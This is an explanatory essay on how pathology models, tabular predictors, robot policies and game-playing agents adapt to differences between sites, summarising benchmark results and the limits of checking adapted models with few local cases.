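Pathology has made more progress with X-shifts. Its foundation models, trained on large collections of slides, turn each image into a list of numbers that other software can use for diagnosis. Ideally, these numbers would depend on the tissue and not on who prepared or scanned it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten such models and found that they varied widely in how robust they were to differences between medical centres.

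In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), researchers at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten models to be less sensitive to differences in stains and scanners. Their average score on a robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and all ten also did better on diagnostic and other benchmarks.

One useful kind of training data is images of the same tissue made with different stains or scanners, as in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). Any difference between two such images must come from the stain or scanner, so a model can be trained to ignore it without anyone labeling the tissue.

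A developer can do this once for all laboratories. A new laboratory whose stain resembles those in the training data might then need no local examples, although an index of 0.87 suggests that the medical centre still has some influence.

### Learning to read slides from examples

The most direct test of quick adaptation is to give a general model a few labelled images and see whether it can classify more. Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*, did this with GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model from 2023. They put up to ten labelled images of each type into its context. These are its accuracies on three tasks where guessing would score 50%:

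| Task | No examples | Ten random examples per type | Ten most similar examples per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tumour or normal tissue | 61.7% | 90% | – |
| Two types of colon polyp | 56.7% | 73.3% | 83.4% |
| Breast cancer in a lymph node, or none | 60% | 75% | 88.3% |

Twenty examples took the model from little better than guessing to between 73% and 90%. The last column is less relevant to a new site because a specialised pathology model searched a large labelled collection for the examples most similar to each test image. A laboratory with only twenty labelled images has no such collection to search, so the random examples are a fairer guide to what it could expect.

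Even with the best examples, GPT-4V was still 10 points behind the specialised model on the polyps, though that model could use the whole labelled collection. On a harder task with eight types of tissue, 40 examples reduced the gap to specialised models from about 62 points to between 18 and 19. Without examples, GPT-4V had labelled every image of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, as tumour.

These results don't isolate the effect of moving to a new laboratory. GPT-4V was learning an unfamiliar task, which should be harder than adjusting to one laboratory's version of a task it already does well. But Ferber and colleagues used only polyps on which all seven pathologists agreed, which made the polyp test easier.

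Examples don't help every model. *SMMILE* (2025) tested 15 models on medical problems written by eleven experts, and examples improved their open-ended answers by only 8% on average. A single irrelevant example could lower performance by up to 9.5%. *MedGPT-oss* (2026) reports that one example raised its model's score on the Patient-trial task from 48.8% to 55.6%. Of the five other models tested on it, two improved and three got worse. Both papers predate the strongest models of late 2026, which probably use examples better, but a site should still check that its examples help.

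### Learning from a few rows of a table

Tabular data is a harder test because Y|X-shifts, changes in how the outcome relates to the inputs, are more common in it. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used census data to predict income, house moves and public health insurance. They trained a model on 20,000 people in one US state and applied it in another, repeating this for 7,650 combinations of task, training state and target state.

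Zeng and colleagues first turned each row into a sentence, such as "The age is 42", and had a language model convert it into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A small neural network then made the prediction from the embedding. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would make the differences between states easier to learn. To adapt to the new state, they fine-tuned only the small network, using 32 labelled people from that state. They used another 32 to choose the settings.

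On health insurance, this raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 1.2 points across all pairs of states, but by 5.4 points across the 500 pairs with the strongest Y|X-shifts. In those 500 pairs, the adapted model also beat XGBoost, a standard method for tables, by 2.2 points. On income, the benefit was marginal. So a few dozen labelled cases can partly correct a change of meaning, and they help most where the change is large. The comparison models were also trained in the original state, so the results don't show how close the adapted model came to one trained on thousands of local people.

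Zeng and colleagues report that their method clearly beat in-context learning, but the comparison was uneven. The fine-tuned network had data from both the old state and the new one, while each in-context model had data from only one. TabPFN, which is built for tables, received data on 1,024 people from the old state, and GPT-4o mini received data on 32 people from the new one.

A closer comparison kept the small network fixed and gave it the 32 local people as a single extra embedding. For predicting income, this worked about as well as fine-tuning. It did worse than fine-tuning on the other two tasks, and on house moves it did worse than no adaptation. But compressing 32 people into one embedding probably loses much of the detail, so a model given all 32 rows might do better.

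Giving the fine-tuned model a Wikipedia description of each state's economy also had mixed effects, raising the health insurance score by 1.4 points on average but lowering the score for house moves.

Newer in-context models for tables are stronger, but they don't always beat older methods. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on medical data. TabPFN-3 was slightly ahead on small tables (0.842 against 0.828 for diabetes, within the margin of error) but behind on two large collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792). This fits the view that in-context learning is most useful when a site has few records, though neither model had to move from one hospital to another.

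Researchers have only recently begun to test in-context table models by moving them to a new site. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (July 2026), which uses three datasets, describes itself as the first such test.

### The macrophage slides

Evidence from pathology suggests that a model probably doesn't need a separate training pipeline to recognise macrophages on each laboratory's slides, contrary to what Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A laboratory's way of preparing slides mainly causes an X-shift, which developers can reduce for many laboratories at once. The model can then learn what a particular laboratory's macrophages look like from labelled examples in its context, and a biologist could label twenty dots on a slide in a few minutes.

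Twenty examples might not be enough. GPT-4V's 73% to 90% would be too low for most research, and none of these studies tested a current model on macrophages. The model would also need more examples if many things on the slides look like macrophages, because it would need some of each. It should do better if the biologist chooses dots that are easy to confuse and explains how she tells them apart.

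The laboratory may also count different cells as macrophages. One biologist might include immature cells that another leaves out. This is a Y|X-shift because the same dot gets a different label, and no number of unlabelled slides would reveal it. Unlike the cause of a hospital's unusual sepsis rate, this rule may be one the biologist can state in a sentence. If she needs a second stain to tell the cells apart, the model will need an image of that stain too.

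### Why checking takes more cases than learning

The biologist would still want to check whether the adapted model is good enough, and that can take many more labelled dots than adapting it did. The model can adapt from a few examples because it has already learned a lot about macrophages, but the check can't assume that this learning applies in the new laboratory, since that is what it tests. The check also needs new dots, because the first twenty were used to adapt the model.

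In Ferber and colleagues' best result with random examples, GPT-4V learned from twenty images to recognise colon tumours with 90% accuracy. But they tested it on only 60 images, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 97%. Narrowing the margin to three points either way would take about 380 test images. If the laboratory can tolerate only one error in a hundred, the model would have to classify about 300 randomly chosen dots without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it meets that standard.

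Small improvements are even harder to confirm. Zeng and colleagues adapted each model with 32 people and chose its settings with another 32, but tested it on 20,000 people from the new state. If a model is right 70% of the time, a test on 32 people has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. A site that tested its model on so few people could easily miss a gain of five points, or mistake a loss for a gain.

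A site needs even more observations when the outcome is rare. Zech and colleagues had 3,807 X-rays from Indiana, but only 39 showed pneumonia. As a result, the combined model's AUC of 0.815 there had a confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. For the models trained on a single source, the intervals were too wide to rule out a substantial loss of accuracy.

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of sepsis cases its model catches, to within five percentage points. If the true share is 60%, it needs about 370 patients with sepsis. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 such patients among 103,818 encounters in just over a year, so it would have to wait about 11 weeks and follow about 21,000 encounters. A smaller hospital would take longer. Past records can shorten the wait if they contain everything the model needs and the hospital has not changed since.

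Using the model can also distort the check. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert might prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. A hospital can avoid the problem by first running a new model without showing its alerts to staff, but the four hospital systems could not test both models this way because they relied on the alerts for patient care.

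Evidence from other sites can reduce the number of local cases needed. If a model has adapted well at fifty laboratories with similar slides, the next laboratory can reasonably expect the same and might check only a few dozen dots, concentrating on the difficult ones. A new site can rely less on earlier results the more they vary. AUCs for Epic's first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so they gave a hospital little idea of how well the model would work there.

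## Physical differences: robots adapting to new loads, friction and surfaces

A robot can measure within a fraction of a second whether its arm moved as far as the command should have moved it, while a hospital may wait weeks to learn whether a prediction was right. Every movement therefore gives the robot a labelled observation with almost no extra work. This makes slippery floors, worn joints and unusual loads some of the easiest site differences to learn, as long as the movement does no harm.

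Images often don't give a robot enough information to choose the right action. A full mug can look exactly like an empty one but need different handling, just as the same blood marker called for different predictions at two hospitals. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated test of a robot policy, the network that turns images and sensor readings into movements. Changing the physics, the table and the camera position together cut the policy's success rate from 91.8% to 44.2%, while changes to appearance and layout alone lowered it by at most six points.

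### Preparing for many floors in advance

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) showed in *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation) how to prepare a robot for such differences during training. Their robot, the four-legged A1, weighed about 12 kilograms and walked without a camera.

"RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots" first trained a walking policy in simulation while varying the load, motor strength, friction and terrain. The simulator has exact values for these properties, and a small network compressed them from 17 numbers into a code of eight, which the policy received as input. The network and the policy were trained together, so the code keeps mainly what affects how the robot should walk.

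A robot on a real floor isn't given the floor's properties, so the researchers trained another network to estimate the code from the robot's last half-second of movement. This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently on oil than on concrete, or under a heavy load. During this training, the simulated robot walked using the network's own poor early estimates, so the network also learned from stumbles. On the real robot, all weights stay fixed while the network updates the code ten times a second and the policy uses the latest code to choose movements a hundred times a second.

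The robot recognises its conditions much as a model recognises a type of firm from its invoices. Two physical properties can have the same effect, but the robot doesn't need to tell them apart to choose the right next step. In simulation, a version that estimated the 17 properties directly succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for RMA.

In simulation, a policy that received the true code succeeded 76.2% of the time, and one without the adaptation network succeeded 52.1% of the time. Half a second of movement therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit of knowing the physics exactly. A slower method, which adjusted the code after trial walks, succeeded only 41.7% of the time because the conditions kept changing before it could adapt.

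RMA adapted in less than a second on the real A1, with no further training. An earlier method needed four to eight minutes of walking data, and a robot that walks badly for that long may damage itself. The A1 never failed on sand, mud or dirt. With plastic on its feet to make them slip, it crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs. It walked down stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of runs. It also carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although the heaviest load in training was six kilograms. The training also included no stairs or sinking ground, so new conditions can be manageable if they affect the legs in familiar ways. The samples were small, however, with only five trials per method in most indoor tests.

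### Correcting a policy that is already trained

RMA has to be part of the robot's training. Many newer robots instead use large general policies whose developers did not vary the physics this way. RoboAda, published in November 2026, leaves such a policy unchanged and corrects the commands it sends to the robot:

1. The policy plans a short series of movements, called a chunk. Suppose one of them is 4 centimetres to the left.
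2. The robot carries out the chunk, and sensors in its joints record the actual motion. Suppose the arm moved only 2 centimetres.
3. A network trained on the normal robot calculates which command would have produced that motion there. The answer is 2 centimetres, so the robot now has one example of how its response has changed.
4. RoboAda weighs three explanations for each direction of movement. Perhaps nothing has changed. Perhaps the robot scales or shifts every command by a constant amount. Or perhaps its response depends on the situation, as when a load appears only after the gripper closes. An explanation gains weight when it correctly predicts new examples.
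5. RoboAda then chooses the commands for the next chunk that should come closest to the plan, given those weights. It repeats the process after every chunk and gradually discounts old examples.

The weights form a posterior, and they make the correction cautious. If the only doubt is how strongly the robot responds, the rule simplifies to:

command = planned movement × (sum of weight × strength) ÷ (sum of weight × strength²)

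Suppose the robot responds either normally (strength 1) or at half strength (0.5). If both are equally likely, a planned movement of 4 centimetres becomes a command of 4.8 centimetres. The command rises to about 6.8 centimetres at 90% confidence in half strength, and to 8 centimetres at certainty. A robot that doubled its commands too soon would overshoot if it were still responding normally.

Zhang and colleagues tested RoboAda only in simulation, with five policies on the 40 tasks of LIBERO, a benchmark in which a robot arm handles everyday objects. They introduced eleven physical changes, including weakened joints, delayed commands and a hidden load. RoboAda raised the average success rate across the five policies from 27.8% to 62.9%. In a separate test, they made every movable object 100 times heavier without changing how it looked.

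| Policy | Eleven changes, policy alone | With RoboAda | Heavier objects, policy alone | With RoboAda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 25.1% | 73.2% | 58.0% | 76.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 23.5% | 51.9% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 55.7% | 60.3% | 73.8% |
| π0.5 | 35.0% | 71.2% | 63.0% | 72.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 26.8% | 62.3% | 58.5% | 75.0% |

A hundredfold increase in weight is less extreme than it sounds, because the typical LIBERO object weighs only 23 grams. The heavy version weighs 2.3 kilograms, about as much as a full saucepan.

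The researchers tracked RoboAda's estimates but didn't count how often it identified the true change. When they reduced the robot's response to 30%, 50% or 70% of each command, the median estimate reached the true value within four to six chunks. With no change, it stayed at 100%. They also compared RoboAda with a version that received the true strength, offset and delay. On changes of that kind, that version succeeded 82.9% of the time, RoboAda 77.9% and the uncorrected policy 29.2%. RoboAda therefore closed 91% of the gap between the uncorrected policy and the informed version. On another set of steady disturbances, it closed 74%.

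Four to six chunks take 64 to 96 control steps, a large part of a short job. In one example with a heavy load, the corrected robot finished in 167 steps. A robot that kept its estimate from one job to the next would need these steps only when something changed.

RoboAda also did better than seven other adaptation methods on Cosmos Policy. It succeeded in 69.6% of trials with a physical change. The next best method, GrBAL, which uses recent movements to update a learned model of the robot, succeeded in 52.3%, and a method in the style of RMA succeeded in 44.8%. When nothing had changed, RoboAda matched the original policy's 95%, but GrBAL reduced success to 81.3%. Many sites will have no unusual physics, and an adaptation method shouldn't make a robot worse there.

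RoboAda avoids most of this harm by including "nothing has changed" among its possible explanations. When the researchers added random errors to the commands, a version that always assumed scaling and shifting lowered success from 58.9% to 50.9%, because it treated them as a real change. Weighing all three explanations raised success to 62.8%.

The comparison probably overstates RoboAda's advantage. Its developers had to rebuild the rival methods for a type of policy none was designed for, so RMA's 44.8% is a poor guide to the original method's performance. Several of the test changes also matched RoboAda's explanations exactly. On joint faults based on another group's benchmark, RoboAda's lead over GrBAL fell from 17.3 points to 6.6, and GrBAL did better on the hardest combination of faults.

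### Learning from a failed lift

Some physical differences require the robot to change its plan. For example, if a metal bar is heavier at one end, stronger commands won't keep it level, so the robot has to grip it somewhere else. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called SCOUT.

SCOUT represents the hidden physics as a list of numbers called a belief. One network uses the belief to choose an action, and another uses it to predict the result. After each attempt, SCOUT adjusts the belief to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual results, then uses the corrected belief to choose the next action. The networks' weights stay fixed. The networks learned to use these corrections during training, from sequences that included deliberate mistakes.

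RoboAda's explanations are easier for an engineer to read, but someone has to list them in advance, whereas SCOUT learns its own description during training. SCOUT also learns more from each failure than a robot that records only success or failure, because the direction and angle of a bar's tilt show which way to move the grip and how far.

In simulation, SCOUT needed 2.8 attempts on average to pick up an uneven bar, compared with 5.0 for a similar policy that did not adapt. A network that read the same history without correcting a belief needed 3.4, so most of the improvement came from using past attempts. Correcting the belief mattered more for doors that looked identical but opened in one of four ways. Within 20 steps, SCOUT opened 97% of them, the history-reading network 68% and the policy without adaptation 61%.

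Li and colleagues then tried SCOUT on a real uneven bar, after training it only in simulation. It needed an average of 2.2 attempts to pick up the bar, compared with 3.3 without adaptation, and 2.9 attempts to push it, compared with 5.6. These averages cover three positions of the bar's centre of mass, with ten trials per method at each position.

### Changing the weights without a reward

Robots usually learn by reinforcement from a reward, such as a score for walking at the requested speed. A simulator can calculate that score, but it isn't available on a warehouse floor. RMA, RoboAda and SCOUT need no reward at a new site because they learn from how the robot or object moves. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) presents TEMPO, which also needs no reward there but changes the policy's weights.

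TEMPO reuses the critic, a network that learns during training to estimate how much future reward an action will bring. Developers normally discard the critic after training. TEMPO keeps it fixed and repeatedly adjusts the policy towards actions with higher ratings, concentrating on recent situations with low ratings, where the robot is probably performing poorly. Because the critic learned under the old conditions, its predictions can be confident but wrong under new ones. TEMPO therefore also favours actions whose predicted reward is less certain, which makes the policy less likely to follow a few overconfident ratings.

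In simulated tests that combined an added load with slippery or rocky ground, TEMPO raised the average reward from 11.2 to 14.1. It also improved a simulated RMA policy beyond what RMA's own adaptation achieved. On a real four-legged Unitree Go2, the researchers attached weights to two of the calves and let the robot adapt for four minutes. Its score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of a possible 150. The test on the real robot consisted of 25 three-second trials, five for each of five commands.

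| Method | What it changes at the new site | Experience it uses | Evidence from real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | A code of eight numbers | Half a second of movement | Walking on oil, sand, stairs and under loads |
| RoboAda | The commands sent to the robot | Four to six chunks to estimate the change | None |
| SCOUT | A belief about the object | About two to four attempts | Picking up and pushing an uneven bar |
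| TEMPO | The policy's weights | Four minutes in the real test | Walking with weighted legs |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods from the table, but all the methods adapt within minutes. Only TEMPO changes the policy's weights, so earlier safety tests may no longer apply. However, its simulated robots performed as well as before when they returned to normal ground.

### Learning how the site wants the job done

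*In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), separates learning how things respond from learning what people want. A robot can discover that a connector fits tightly by pushing it and measuring the resistance, but it needs an instruction, a correction or a demonstration to learn that a particular factory fits the left connector first.

A robot's estimate of resistance and its knowledge of the assembly order can change independently. A new tool may make the estimate useless while the assembly order stays the same. A new customer may want the same parts assembled in a different order with the same tools. The robot should therefore store the two separately, so that it can replace one without losing the other.

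Robots don't always follow what they are shown or told. Huang and colleagues report that, in tests in familiar simulated scenes, policies often did the task they associated with a scene even when instructed to do another. In *StellaVLA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to use a demonstration in its context. Software first turns the demonstration into a list of steps, each with a picture and a written description of the movement. The policy's weights stay fixed at the new site.

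On LIBERO, again in simulation, their policy succeeded 98.8% of the time with the correct demonstration, 62.4% with none and 44.9% with a demonstration of another task. On the tasks where similar scenes have different goals, the wrong demonstration reduced success from 99.6% to zero, so the policy was clearly using the demonstration. But comparing these figures overstates how much a demonstration helps, because the policy was trained with one. A similar policy trained without demonstrations scored 96.6%, so on familiar tasks the whole method added only about two percentage points.

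Demonstrations seem more useful when the task is new. On the hardest level of a simulated test of unfamiliar task sequences, StellaVLA succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 26% for π0.5, the strongest earlier model overall. On LIBERO, most of the useful information was in the written part of the demonstration, which worked as well alone as with the pictures. The pictures alone gave a 92.9% success rate. For tasks like these, a site could store its demonstrations as text.

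On a real arm, StellaVLA succeeded in 85% of attempts at four familiar tasks and 75% of attempts at two tasks with changed objects. It then had to put blocks in the first drawer, although every real training example of that task had used the second. Neither StellaVLA nor the two other policies tested completed the task in ten attempts each. StellaVLA got furthest, averaging 1.9 out of 4 points for progress.

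For a person, a different drawer would be one of the smallest differences between sites. The failure shows that a robot can have a suitable demonstration and still be unable to act on it. However, StellaVLA is a small model whose training included only 125 recordings from the real robot, so larger policies may well manage the first drawer.

### Where adaptation fails

Conditions missing from training affect some tasks more than others. The real A1 carried twice its heaviest training load, but SCOUT had trouble even with gaps inside its training range. Li and colleagues trained SCOUT in simulation on three of five ranges of the bar's centre of mass, then tested it on the other two. It needed 4.6 attempts to pick up the bar in the new ranges and 2.3 in the familiar ones. The policy without adaptation, which had trained on the full range, did only slightly worse, at 5.0 attempts. When the hidden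 property was friction, the gaps made little difference.

RoboAda can adapt to changes it wasn't trained on, but only if different commands can correct for them. A motor at half strength, for example, may be unable to produce a fast movement whatever the command. When simulated objects became 200 times heavier, RoboAda raised Cosmos Policy's success rate only from 36.8% to 45.0%. It also can't help if the policy has misinterpreted the image or selected the wrong object.

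Conditions can also change while the robot works. In *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026), a simulated arm carries a load that grows from 0.1 to 4 kilograms. The method keeps updating its estimate from recent movements but doesn't forecast the next change. An estimate based on the past half-second is good enough for a tank that fills slowly, but could be too late for a load that suddenly shifts.

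Robots can detect some other properties only through contact that may be dangerous. The A1's code changed after its feet had begun to slip, and the robot still failed on one oily crossing in ten. RoboAda can't detect a heavy object until the robot has gripped it. Sometimes a small test movement solves this, such as raising a box by a centimetre before carrying it. *RopeFormer* (2026) describes In-Context World Modeling, a method that infers the properties of a robot system from short movements the robot makes for itself.

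A robot can't learn exactly how much force will break a glass vial by handling it gently. For properties like this, it needs a label, a specification or someone who knows. Some actions also can't be repeated safely. Huang and colleagues point out that a robot can usually retry an insertion, but repeating a dose has different consequences. Keeping lessons from earlier trials also helps. The system in *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026) turns a robot's physical trials into lessons and stores each with the conditions under which it applies.

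Finally, the robot may lack the skills or sensors it needs. The A1 sometimes fell on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that a reliable walking robot needs to see. In Xu and colleagues' simulated tests of long tasks, every policy scored close to zero on the harder levels, with or without a demonstration. More observations of the site would not fix these failures. The robots need better sensors or further training, which a developer can often provide once for many sites.

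## Unwritten rules found by trial and feedback

Some of what a newcomer needs to know isn't written down anywhere, and no sensor can measure it. For example, a purchasing office may send back any order that arrives after noon on a Friday, although nobody there would call this a rule. Unless someone warns it, an agent can discover this pattern only by placing orders, noticing which ones come back and working out what they have in common.

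Unlike in the invoice example, the agent here has to produce the evidence itself, so its choice of what to try matters. If an order comes back and the agent resubmits it on a different day, with a different supplier and in different words, it can't tell from an approval which change made the difference. The agent also has to be willing to give up its first explanation. If it wrongly decides that the office dislikes a certain supplier and stops using that supplier, it will never see evidence of its mistake.

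Each test also takes the place of a job the agent could have done in a way that already works. This is the trade-off between exploration (trying something new to learn from it) and exploitation (using the best method found so far). Suppose an agent's usual way of scheduling deliveries scores 60. An untried way has a one-in-five chance of scoring 90 and otherwise scores 30, and one attempt will show which. That attempt scores 42 on average (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30), which is 18 points below the usual way. A success raises the score of every later delivery by 30 points, so the test adds an average of 6 points per later delivery (0.2 × 30). The test is therefore worth running if more than three deliveries remain after it. An agent that will stay for a year should test far more than one that leaves tomorrow, and should do most of its testing early.

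### Twenty games with hidden rules

Most tests of agents can't distinguish learning a rule from remembering it, because the rules of offices and software are already in the training data. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 20 text games with new rules, some deliberately counterintuitive. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. In each game, the player reads a description of the situation, picks from a list of permitted actions and sees what happens. The player gets a score at the end of each episode, which is one complete play of the game.

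Each agent played 15 of the games for five episodes and the five hardest for ten. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could improve only by using what it kept from earlier episodes. Li and colleagues ran every agent three times from scratch and gave the hardest games triple weight. They scaled the scores so that 100 is the best result they could prove or estimate for each game. The gain in the last column is the average score in the last two or three episodes minus that in the first two or three.

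| Player | Highest score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
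| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

The improvement seems to come from experience. In a simpler harness, Opus 5 gained 11.4 points when it could read the full record of its earlier episodes, but its scores fell by 5.1 points when it lost the record after every episode.

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top human reached a higher peak than any agent, but that human score of 84.3 may combine results from up to twenty different people. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and once the results were in, the researchers picked whoever had scored highest in that game. Each agent's figure is an average of three runs with no such selection. The average student's peak of 43.6 was lower than that of every agent tested except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode.

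The conditions differed in other ways. Unlike the students, the agents could write programs to analyse the results. The students received a bonus for the highest scores, which may have encouraged them to gamble on new strategies at the expense of their average. Opus 5.5 was also at a disadvantage because the researchers tested it only in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding harness. Moving Opus 5 from OpenCode to Anthropic's Claude Code raised its peak by 7.3 points, and Opus 5.5 would need only 4.2 more points to match the top students.

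The best agents learned these unfamiliar rules about as well as the best of some 25 students, and much better than a typical one. The students did better than Opus 5.5 in games that reward finding a new strategy, such as GemForge, where players combine ingredients into gems, but worse in games that need long sequences of steps or exact calculation.

### The same rules in new surroundings

The ten re-shuffled games are the closest to the problem of moving between sites, because their characters, menus or layouts change from one episode to the next while the underlying rule stays the same. In Poisoner, for example, the player serves dishes to a king whose tastes never change, but each banquet has a new menu. An agent will do better at the next banquet if it remembers that the king accepts any dish that isn't hot, rather than that he liked the first dish on the list.

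Li and colleagues compared how fast agents improved over ten episodes when the surroundings changed and when they stayed the same:

| Agent | Points gained per episode, same surroundings | Points gained per episode, new surroundings | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 | 88% |
| Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 | 86% |
| Kimi K3 in OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 | 52% |
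| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 | 46% |

Of these agents, Sonnet 5 improved fastest when its surroundings stayed the same and slowest when they changed. A test in one unchanging place can therefore give the wrong idea of which agent will cope best in many places. Two other agents improved slightly faster in new surroundings, probably by chance, since results on these games vary a good deal from run to run. The comparison doesn't include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

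In SynergyCorp, an office game, each episode has new bosses, and what pleases a boss depends on visible traits of the boss's desk. The logs show that by the tenth episode, Opus 5 had learned which traits went with which preferences, so it often chose well immediately and scored 137, the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash spent one action testing each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 worked out every boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67. Similarly, a newcomer who has worked in several hospitals may learn from how a ward arranges its trolleys something that would otherwise take a day of mistakes to discover.

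The analogy is limited because a real move can also change the rule itself. For example, the same blood marker can predict sepsis at one hospital and recent surgery at another. In the re-shuffled games, the agent can always trust what it learned about the rule, but at a real site it would first have to find out which of its old rules still hold.

### How agents stop looking

Agents often stopped exploring once they had found something that partly worked. In one run of GemForge, Opus 5 tried to combine two high-value gems and failed. It concluded that it should never combine gems of that grade, treated its list of recipes as complete, and repeated a plan worth 426 points out of a possible 791.

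Summaries can make this worse. Another Opus 5 agent used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each episode. The agent had tried one combination, jade with opal, and got slag. By the fifth episode its instructions prohibited every combination at that level and the one above, and its score had not improved since the third. One failure should have made other combinations look somewhat less promising, but the instructions ruled them out entirely, and an agent that obeys such instructions won't collect the evidence that could correct them.

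An agent with the full record can see that it tried only one pair. This may be why keeping raw records sometimes beat the methods that condense them. With Kimi K3, the full record gave the highest peak (63.3) and the largest gain of the six methods compared. But with Opus 5, EvoTest peaked at 66.1 and the full record at 60.9. Li and colleagues don't claim that the gem example explains the overall difference. They suggest linking each saved rule to the observations behind it, which would let an agent keep short notes and still check them.

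They also argue that people explore more than agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the sequences of actions in one episode and the next was 0.54 for the top three students and 0.66 for agents. After a bad episode, students set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, and agents 22%. But the second comparison includes only 39 bad episodes by students, too few to rule out chance. Its agents all used Opus 5 with preset methods, one of which erased their memory after every episode.

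People also stop testing early. In Model Auditor, a game about predicting the output of an unknown machine, the two highest-scoring students ran dozens of tests in the first episodes and none in the last. The logs don't show whether they were tired, bored or sure of the answer.

Knowing the rules was not always enough. In Haunted Inn, Opus 5 correctly noted which guests could not have adjacent rooms, but it placed each arrival without planning ahead and had no safe room left for the last one. In the next episode, it held some rooms back.

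### Puzzles without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a better-known test of the same ability. Its abstract puzzle games come with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to work out both the rules and what counts as winning. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve all of the games, and the best AI systems scored below 1%.

Early models often failed because they misjudged which explanations to keep. In May, the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that some models dropped a correct explanation and others kept a wrong one. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

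Such figures were out of date within months. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. In November it lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

The number of actions matters more here than the score, because it measures how many observations the model needed. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the baseline. Leaving out people who gave up makes this baseline harder to beat. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after AI learned to solve the games.

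These results depend heavily on what the model retains between moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. A second harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when the conversation gets long. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports newer scores for the standard harness of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same kind of change tripled GPT-5.6's score.

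The model is the same in both harnesses, so much of what looked like an inability to learn was the model losing its evidence and unfinished reasoning between moves. Some developers go further and make the agent use its records. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an agent called Retrodict, which logs every frame of a game and can act on a theory about the rules only if the theory accounts for everything in the log. A workplace agent could likewise test its theories against old orders before risking a new one.

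A score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's peak of 76.2 on *Learn2Play Bench*, because ARC-AGI-3 compares the model with ordinary people, while *Learn2Play Bench* compares it with the best possible result. Each ARC-AGI-3 game also has a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. In the purchasing office, the same order might go through one Friday because a different clerk was on duty, so a single result would be much weaker evidence.

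### Learning over a working day

Games last minutes or hours and have few rules. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (July 2026) covers longer and more realistic work. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software engineering, professional documents and mathematical proofs. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task, and agents work on each one for at least 12 hours.

An agent gets feedback in two ways. It can run its own tests as often as it likes, and it can submit its work to a judge that checks it against hidden cases and returns a score, a verdict or a list of faults. The researchers recorded each agent's best score so far over about 38,000 hours of work. Averaged over all tasks, the scores closely followed a curve:

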